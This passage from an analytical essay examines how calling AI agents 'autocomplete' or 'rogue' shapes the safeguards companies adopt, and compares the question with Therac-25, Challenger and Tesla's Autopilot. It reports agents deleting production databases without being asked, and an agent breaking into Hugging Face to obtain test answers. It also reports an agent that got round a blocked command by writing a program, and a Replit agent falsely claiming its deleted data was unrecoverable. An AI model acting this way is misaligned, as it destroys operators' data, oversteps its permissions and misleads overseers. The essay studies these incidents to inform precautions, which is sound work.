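Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. He also blamed the storage of backups in the same place as the data. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. He left the model's own responsibility to be discussed in a later article. He mostly demanded safeguards that Railway would have to build: confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete, tokens with narrower permissions, backups kept elsewhere and published recovery times.

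Railway disputed some of this. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already offered tokens with narrower access, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

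### "Next word predictor" and "very, very smart"

Abdelwahab's article makes the clearest deflationary claim in any of these cases, calling the agent a "next word predictor machine" that did what such a machine does. A few lines earlier, however, he writes that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and his title says that it "wants" to destroy the database. The claim did not lead him to favour looser controls. He argues that a hosting company should delay destructive actions and make them easy to undo, because an agent often has no reliable sense of which systems a business depends on and tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands sent by software, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to review how it presents tokens.

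Grigorev, by contrast, told Rootly that models are "very, very smart" and that one that "wants to delete your production database" will find a way. He repeats a story from social media about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a small program that did the same thing. He concludes that blocking individual commands is not enough and that an agent should have no access to a live database. The two practitioners describe agents in nearly opposite ways, but both want safeguards that work whatever the model does.

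This weakly supports the rival hypothesis that doubt about understanding leads to stricter controls. Railway had a furious customer and a large audience, so it would have had to act whatever its staff thought about language models. The 48-hour delay was already in its dashboard before the incident. Abdelwahab may have used the description to explain a decision Railway had made for other reasons.

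### What an agent's confession can establish

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive action nobody had requested, and "violated every principle" it was given. Crane published the reply as a written confession and described the agent as "on the record". The Replit agent had written something similar nine months earlier, saying that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

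A model generates an agent's confession like any other output, from a conversation that may include its rules, the commands it ran and an angry question, even though the result reads like a witness statement. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes this point, and adds that models often produce text that will appease the user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* likewise attributes the grovelling to the obsequious models that also power consumer chatbots.

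Parts of an agent's confession can still be accurate. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, which could be checked against a log of its actions. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked could not be confirmed from any log. That agent also said the data could not be restored, which was easy to check and turned out to be wrong. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up recoverable data, and the agent's explanation would have done more harm than the deletion.

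A company can easily test how much an agent's confession adds to the log. It can give the same log to another model that had no part in the incident and ask it to explain, in the first person, why it deleted the data. If this model writes much the same confession, the original added nothing to the log. The company can also ask the first agent ten times and see whether its reasons change. Neither test depends on whether models understand anything. Aircraft carry flight recorders partly because people also give unreliable accounts of their own motives.

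A manager who accepts the confession will think of the agent as an employee who knew the rules and broke them. The obvious remedies are then clearer rules or a better model. By Crane's account, PocketOS already had both. Its instructions forbade destructive commands unless a user requested them, and it was paying for what he called the best model on sale. He concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", which he could have learned from the instructions and the log without the confession.

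### Whether the agent at Hugging Face was "rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws when an agent running on them broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data, to get the test answers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and headline writers called the agent "rogue".

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), although he also described the agent's method as cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the model behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, not that it had malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was "definitely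 on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree more about what "asked" covers than about the facts. OpenAI asked for a good result on a test, and no sensible person would have read that as a request for a break-in. A company that accepts Woodward's description has a reason to write tighter tasks and restrict what an agent can reach while it works on them. A company that accepts Hobbhahn's also has a reason to work on the model itself, so that it keeps to limits nobody thought to spell out. A company can accept either description without deciding whether models have goals. Both men also faulted OpenAI's precautions. Woodward called letting the agent get so far "probably slightly reckless", and Hobbhahn said that a company building such a system has "to be able to contain it".

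OpenAI announced in a post that its new monitoring looks at all of an agent's steps together instead of judging them one by one. A sequence can be alarming even when every step looks routine, as when a clerk changes an address on Monday, a phone number on Tuesday and a bank account on Wednesday. Stephen Casper of Harvard University was surprised that OpenAI had not already been doing this.

The monitoring may not have been a response to the Hugging Face breach. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) notes that OpenAI published the post the day before it disclosed the breach, and that the post was about another internal agent it had shut down. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors what agents do on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that isn't monitored by default. The public record does not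 show whether the new monitoring covers that system.

### What each explanation pays for

The table compares the explanations with the safeguards that the companies announced.

| Incident | Explanation, and who gave it | Safeguards announced | Where the effort went |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Amazon: "user error", "not AI" | Peer review for production access; others not named | Permissions and review |
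| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Amazon: user error with too broad an impact. Early draft: "GenAI-assisted changes" | New guidance; "controlled friction" on about 335 systems | Review |
| Replit, July 2025 | Chief executive: the agent did something that "should never be possible". Agent: "catastrophic failure on my part" | Separate databases; better undo; planning-only mode | Permissions and recovery |
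| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Founder: "my fault" | Independent backups; restore tests; deletion protection; agents no longer run Terraform | Permissions and recovery |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder: failures by Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Railway: a "next word predictor machine" with too powerful a token | 48-hour delay on deletions; delayed deletion of backups; review of how tokens are presented | Recovery and permissions |
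| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI: "unprecedented". Headlines: "rogue" | Monitoring of full sequences of actions, perhaps not in response | Monitoring |

"User error" and "the model misbehaved" concern different parts of the same risk. For one agent over one year, a company could write

$$\text{expected loss}=a\times d\times m\times L$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent has access to something valuable, $d$ the chance that it attempts a destructive action if it does, $m$ the chance that no reviewer or monitor stops the attempt, and $L$ the loss that remains once the company has restored what it can. Someone who blames the user will want to reduce $a$ with tighter permissions and $m$ with human review. Someone who blames the model will want to reduce $d$ with further training or a different model, and $m$ with automated monitoring.

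With invented figures of 50% for $a$, 4% for $d$, no checks and a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Tighter permissions that reduce $a$ to 5% lower it to $2,000. A better model that halves $d$, combined with monitoring that stops three attempts in four, lowers it to $2,500. Either explanation could therefore lead the company to a reasonable result.

Once the company has tightened its permissions, the better model and the monitoring save only $1,750 a year instead of $17,500. A manager who compares those savings with the price may well turn them down, and may be right to. The explanation a company accepts first can therefore determine which kind of safeguard it buys and make the other kind look like poor value.

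Neither explanation draws attention to $L$. Backups that reduce the loss to $50,000 would on their own cut the expected loss to $1,000 a year, the lowest of the three results. People tend to think about backups after an incident because they have just discovered that theirs don't work. Grigorev and Crane both learned that deleting their databases also deleted the backups they were counting on, which would have happened no matter who or what sent the command.

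The formula also assumes that $a$ and $d$ are separate, which can be wrong. Crane thought he had given the agent a test environment to work in, but the agent found a key to the live environment in a file unrelated to its task. When an agent searches for ways to finish a job, its real access includes every key it can find and everything those keys unlock, so a list of its intended permissions will understate $a$. "User error" accurately explains such a case but can still leave a company overconfident, because the user fixes the one permission that caused the trouble without changing how the agent searches for access.

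The two explanations also make different people responsible for the fix. A company that runs someone else's model can change permissions immediately, but it can't retrain the model. If it decides that the model misbehaved, it can switch products, buy monitoring or complain to the developer, though PocketOS's experience suggests that complaining may not bring a quick reply. This probably explains much of the pattern in the table. Most of the organisations focused on permissions, review and recovery, whatever they said about the agent, because those were the things they could change. OpenAI, which trains its own models, announced monitoring. But one company is too few to establish a rule, and Amazon, which also makes its own agent, announced peer review.

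Both explanations can become excuses for leaving an agent's access unchanged. A company that blames "user error" may only reprimand one engineer. Amazon did better in its statement about the March outages, since it faulted the systems that had let a single mistake spread. A customer who decides that "the model misbehaved" may just wait for the developer's next release. Suppose the fictional company's invoice agent pays a fraudster. If the head of accounts payable writes "the clerk set the limit too high", someone will probably lower the limit, whereas after "the agent fell for a trick", someone may buy a product for detecting tricks and leave the limit alone.

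No company in these incidents announced that it was loosening its controls because the agent was only software. This is weak evidence against the main hypothesis, because a company under public criticism has to show that it is responding. The best evidence for the hypothesis would be a company that dismissed a deleted database as a glitch in an autocomplete program, changed nothing and told nobody, but such a case would not appear in the table.

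### Why famous incidents can't be counted

These cases are not a reliable guide to whether user error or misbehaving models cause more of the damage, because each became public only when somebody chose to talk about it. Lemkin and Crane posted on social media, Grigorev wrote a newsletter, Amazon's staff spoke to a newspaper, and OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. People are more likely to talk about an incident that makes a good story, and an agent that defies its instructions and then apologises makes a much better story than a badly configured access role.

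Suppose that companies have 1,000 damaging incidents in a year. In 950 of them, someone gave an agent too much access and then a careless command. In the other 50, the agent acted against a clear instruction. If the press reports two of the 950 and five of the 50, readers will see defiance in five of seven cases, or 71%, when the true share is 5%. Published cases could also understate defiance, because companies that sell agents have a reason to keep quiet about it and to blame users for any cases that leak out. Nobody can estimate the true proportions from published cases without knowing how often each kind of incident becomes public.

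Even with a complete list of incidents, a count of AI incidents would depend on whose classifications it used. Amazon classifies the Kiro outage as user error. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to write its entries from news reports, classifies it as an AI incident. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) notes Amazon's explanation but calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events".

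Entries based on news reports can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, but Crane's customers mainly rent out cars. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, and no public source gives the number of agents with access to live databases or the number of actions they take. Five destructive agents would be alarming among 1,000 but rather reassuring among ten million. Surveys do report incident rates, but with the problems of sampling and sponsorship described earlier. A company can get better estimates from its own logs by recording, for each destructive command an agent attempts, whether the permissions allowed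 it, whether an instruction forbade it, and whether anyone or anything stopped it. The company could then estimate the terms in the formula without deciding whose fault each incident was.

The law will not soon require companies to disclose most incidents involving agents. Booth explains that in California and New York, large AI companies have to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The deletion of a car rental software company's database was also far below the threshold.

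## Earlier technologies whose descriptions affected precautions

Investigators have studied a few older accidents far more thoroughly than anyone has studied an incident with an AI agent. Lawsuits and public inquiries turned up internal letters, safety calculations and sworn testimony, which show what people called a machine, how they rated its dangers and which precautions they left out. Nobody can rerun these cases with different descriptions, so they are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. But they include real risk ratings, budgets and deaths, whereas the experiments on descriptions of AI mostly measured only people's opinions and checking behavior.

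### What research on risk perception predicts

In the 1970s, psychologists began to study why the public feared some technologies that experts considered fairly safe. Paul Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how people judged a hazard. Dread was greater when people felt they couldn't control the hazard and when it could kill many of them at once. Unfamiliarity was greater when the hazard was new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. If managers judge risks in the same way, calling an AI agent "just software" should make it seem more familiar and therefore safer. But the public's wish for strict regulation followed dread more closely than unfamiliarity, so the label might not change precautions much. It could matter more for an invoice agent, which inspires little dread under any name and may make managers wary mainly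 because it is new.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, looks at institutions as well as individuals. It compares the scientists, managers, journalists and agencies who pass on news of a hazard to amplifiers, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. Public alarm also depends on what an accident seems to foretell. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that worse is coming. Calling an agent ordinary software should make people react to its accidents more as they do to train wrecks, so a company would correct a wrong payment without asking what its other agents might do.

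The weakening can begin in the risk assessment. In 1984, according to Kasperson and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. It concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public then heard about tainted food and water but not about the emissions.

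Messages can also grow stronger as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk became amplified. Similarly, an engineer's mild doubt about an agent could reach the board as an alarm. Kasperson and colleagues offered their framework for later research to test. It allows for messages to weaken or grow stronger, so it can't be used to predict which will happen in a given company.

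*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) suggests that reassuring people with "it's only software" could backfire. The essay describes the stages risk experts tend to go through as they learn to talk to the public. They first think they only have to get the numbers right, then that they only have to tell people the numbers, and then that they only have to explain them. At the fourth stage, they try to show that the public has accepted similar risks before, and "it's only software" is a message of this kind. Fischhoff thinks such comparisons prove little, because people accept a risk for the sake of a benefit and have no reason to accept an avoidable one that brings them nothing. Audiences also tend to resent the comparisons. A manual for chemical plant managers carried a warning, in capital letters, that using its own table of risk comparisons could severely damage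 their credibility.

Fischhoff calls this history speculative, and the evidence that comparisons backfire comes mostly from the experience of people who tried them. Reactions also depend on the audience. Neighbours of a chemical plant bear its risks and may distrust its owner, whereas a manager who wants to deploy an agent quickly may be glad to hear that it is only software.

Fischhoff's group also developed a method that a company could use. Researchers diagram how experts think a hazard arises, then ask other people to explain it and look for what they leave out. With an invoice agent, they could check whether managers who call it autocomplete leave out the possibility that a stranger's email could lead it to change a supplier's bank details.

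### Therac-25 and software that could not wear out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a machine for treating tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) established this from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times as strong struck a metal target and then passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in its path, it could severely burn the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to guard against this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and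 decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random interference. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ and the wrong mode at $4\times10^{-9}$, but did not justify either figure.

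Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain errors from the first day, and AECL's diagram had no place for such errors. The statement "it only predicts text" can mislead in the same way, by describing a mechanism correctly but leaving out how it might do harm.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She had done this many times and was quick. The software took about eight seconds to set some of the magnets, and it could miss a change typed during that time. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the sensors. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads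 instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to another of her patients, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. AECL's engineer couldn't produce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software error. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. Independent hardware circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

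It is harder to show that AECL left out the hardware protection because of its beliefs about software. The Therac-25 was on the market by late 1982, some months before the safety analysis, so the analysis can't explain the original design. At most, it gave AECL no reason to add the missing locks. Leveson and Turner list overconfidence in software among the causes, but they also note that companies drop hardware protection to save money. They had to infer most of what they say about AECL's management.

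The effects of a different belief, that the machine could not overdose anyone, are better documented. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It modified the machine and told hospitals that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause and X-rayed it. They later wrote that AECL's figure was one reason they had not suspected the machine. In February, AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the injury.

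The missing safeguard here was a proper investigation of each complaint. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic also recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and in November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL turned this down and added the check only in a later programme of repairs, which also included a hardware shutdown that worked independently of the computer.

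AECL may have tested the software so little on its own because much of it came from earlier machines, and people often assume that years of use have made such code safe. But the Therac-20's years of use showed only that its routines were safe on a machine with hardware interlocks. A company can make the same mistake if it treats an agent's year of harmless email drafts as evidence that the agent will pay invoices safely.

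Leveson and Turner object to blaming the accidents on a software error and stopping there, because a complex program always has another bug. They consider "human error" about as unhelpful, and their objection would also apply to Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looked back after thirty years and found the belief that software doesn't fail still widespread. In every software-related accident that Leveson had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Leveson prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bans such probabilities and accepts only evidence that someone can verify. Before it began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme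 had certified. If losses had continued at the old rate and were independent, the chance of such a run would have been

$$e^{-54/3}\approx 1.5\times10^{-8}$$

The improvement was not luck, but the programme changed many things at once, and the ban on probabilities may not have been the change that mattered. A company needs some estimate of likelihood to set a budget, but it could add a column to its risk register for the evidence behind each estimate. Readers could then see how weak the support was for an estimate based only on "it's autocomplete".

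### Challenger and the "operational" shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, gives estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight that range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from managers at NASA, the US space agency. For the main engines, the engineers disagreed among themselves. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent engineer 1 or 2 in 100, while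 NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

Describing the shuttle as a manned vehicle helped NASA officials justify the managers' figure and set aside the record of the most similar machines. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The officials replied that those rockets carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they argued, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

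The philosopher Allinson (1998) reports in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that risk assessors at NASA began with verbal judgements and later converted them to numbers. "Frequent" became 1 in 100, "reasonably probable" 1 in 1,000, "occasional" 1 in 10,000 and "remote" 1 in 100,000. An assessor who chose "remote" rather than "frequent" therefore lowered the estimate a thousandfold without using any data. Many companies use words such as "rare" and "likely" in their risk registers, and converting these words to numbers can make a manager's general impression of an AI agent look like a measurement.

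The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. The chance of such a record, if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, is respectively

$$0.99^{24}\approx0.79\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99999^{24}\approx0.9998$$

Both estimates made a clean record likely, so the record could hardly help anyone choose between them. Damage to the O-rings was much more informative. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which has no safety factor because the designers did not intend the beam to crack.

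NASA also changed its definition of failure for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. US aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA began to count only a blade that had broken completely. Under that definition no engine had failed, and cracks became a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. Feynman accepted that this might be correct, since crews could inspect the blades between flights, but asked how anyone knew that cracks would always grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them.

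The label "operational" came closest to affecting a budget. It meant that the shuttle had left development and could fly routinely. Allinson quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote in her book on the disaster that NASA's leaders followed criteria for an operational system, ignored the fact that the shuttle was still developing, and "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". They reduced spending on safety staff, cut back testing, and let a schoolteacher fly. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the low estimates of risk was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were an airliner. But NASA was short of money and had promised frequent flights, so its leaders may have chosen the word "operational" because it suited cuts they needed to make anyway.

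Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts expecting to find misconduct behind the Challenger launch, but finding in NASA's documents that actions the commission had called violations followed the agency's rules. The press had concluded from the commission's report that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and called the process behind it "the normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage, studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers applied repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and that these seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

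In Vaughan's account, the engineers shared in the error. A passage from the book, quoted in Times Higher Education, describes engineers and managers developing together "a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. Feynman, by contrast, emphasized the gap between the two groups. If Vaughan is right, a company may not be able to rely on its engineers to correct a complacent manager, because the people who handle an agent's small oddities every day may be the first to stop seeing them as warnings.

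Allinson thinks the word "mistake" understates NASA's responsibility. NASA had chosen the booster joint ranked lowest on engineering among four proposals, accepted a shuttle without an escape system, and launched despite engineers' objections the night before. Nobody told the crew about those objections. Allinson argues that Vaughan's own evidence about weakened safety systems contradicts the claim that the error was routine. This criticism is persuasive about NASA's leaders, who chose to cut spending on safety. It is less persuasive against Vaughan's account of the people who reviewed the O-rings flight by flight, since they could follow every rule and still accept a little more damage each time.

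NASA was more careful with the shuttle's flight software. Feynman praised the way it was checked, with an independent team looking for faults in the programmers' work. The team treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and had found only about six. NASA's programmers tested their software as though a fault could kill someone, whereas AECL had assumed its software was reliable simply because it was software. Managers had suggested cutting NASA's tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. But the same budget pressure and talk of routine flights had not yet weakened the testing, so optimistic descriptions do not always reduce precautions.

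### Cars with "Autopilot"

People suspect that inflated names for driver-assistance systems make drivers too careless. Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published Eric Teoh's survey of about 2,000 drivers. The drivers saw the names of five systems but not which companies made them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The share was 33% or less for each of the other names, including "Super Cruise", a system that did allow hands-free driving. Only 6% thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, but that was twice the share for the other systems.

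These differences are too large to be chance, but the name alone may not have caused them. Many respondents must have recognised Tesla's name for its system and remembered its publicity or videos of people misusing it. Teoh also measured what drivers thought was safe, not what they did in a car. A better test would give two groups the same car, tell each group a different name for its driving system, and record how often the drivers looked away from the road.

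In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing its cars was misleading. Two months later, the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not suspend the company's licences. The case was about advertising, so the department did not need to prove that the names had changed how anyone drove.

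In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. It assigned the rest of the responsibility to the driver, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The claims covered the system's design as well as Tesla's warnings, so the verdict does not show how much the name "Autopilot" contributed to the crash.

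### How far the cases resemble AI agents

| | Therac-25 | Challenger | "Autopilot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the description | Understated the hazard by treating software as free of design errors | Understated the hazard by treating the shuttle as routine | Overstated the system's ability |
| Precaution it may have weakened | Hardware locks; investigation of complaints | Testing; safety staff; the response to O-ring damage | The driver's attention |
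| What else contributed | Cost; poor software testing; confusing error messages; broken monitors at one hospital | Tight budgets; launch schedule; choice of booster design | Distraction; the system's design; Tesla's other publicity |
| Main difference from an AI agent | The error appeared whenever someone repeated the same keystrokes quickly enough | Few flights, and years of records on one joint | Drivers supervise from second to second, while managers set an agent's permissions in advance |

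In all three cases, people overestimated the machine. AECL's analysts thought its software was reliable, NASA's leaders thought the shuttle was mature, and some drivers thought their cars could drive themselves. Under the main hypothesis, companies neglect precautions with AI agents because the agents seem too limited to do damage. Nobody in these cases neglected a precaution for that reason, so the cases support the hypothesis only indirectly. "Autopilot" is a better parallel for managers who trust an agent because they think it understands its work.

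Like "it's only autocomplete", the descriptions of the Therac-25 and the shuttle placed a new system in a familiar class and implied a safety record that it had not earned. Someone who hears "autocomplete" may think of a phone suggesting the wrong word, which is usually harmless. Others may think of how often the suggestions are wrong and become more careful, as the rival hypothesis predicts. A deflationary description should therefore weaken precautions mainly when it makes people think of something harmless, rather than something that is just stupid.

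The remedies carry over to AI agents less well than the errors do. A lock on the Therac-25 had to prevent one well-defined condition, a strong beam with the wrong equipment in place. An invoice agent can go wrong in many ways, some of which look exactly like normal work. For example, a limit in the bank's software can stop a payment that is too large, but not a modest payment to the wrong supplier. An invoice agent also faces attackers, which the Therac-25 did not.

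NASA could not tell from the shuttle's 24 flights whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, but a company whose agent takes 2,000 actions a day can distinguish those error rates within a day if someone checks the results. The records can go out of date just as quickly if the vendor updates the model.
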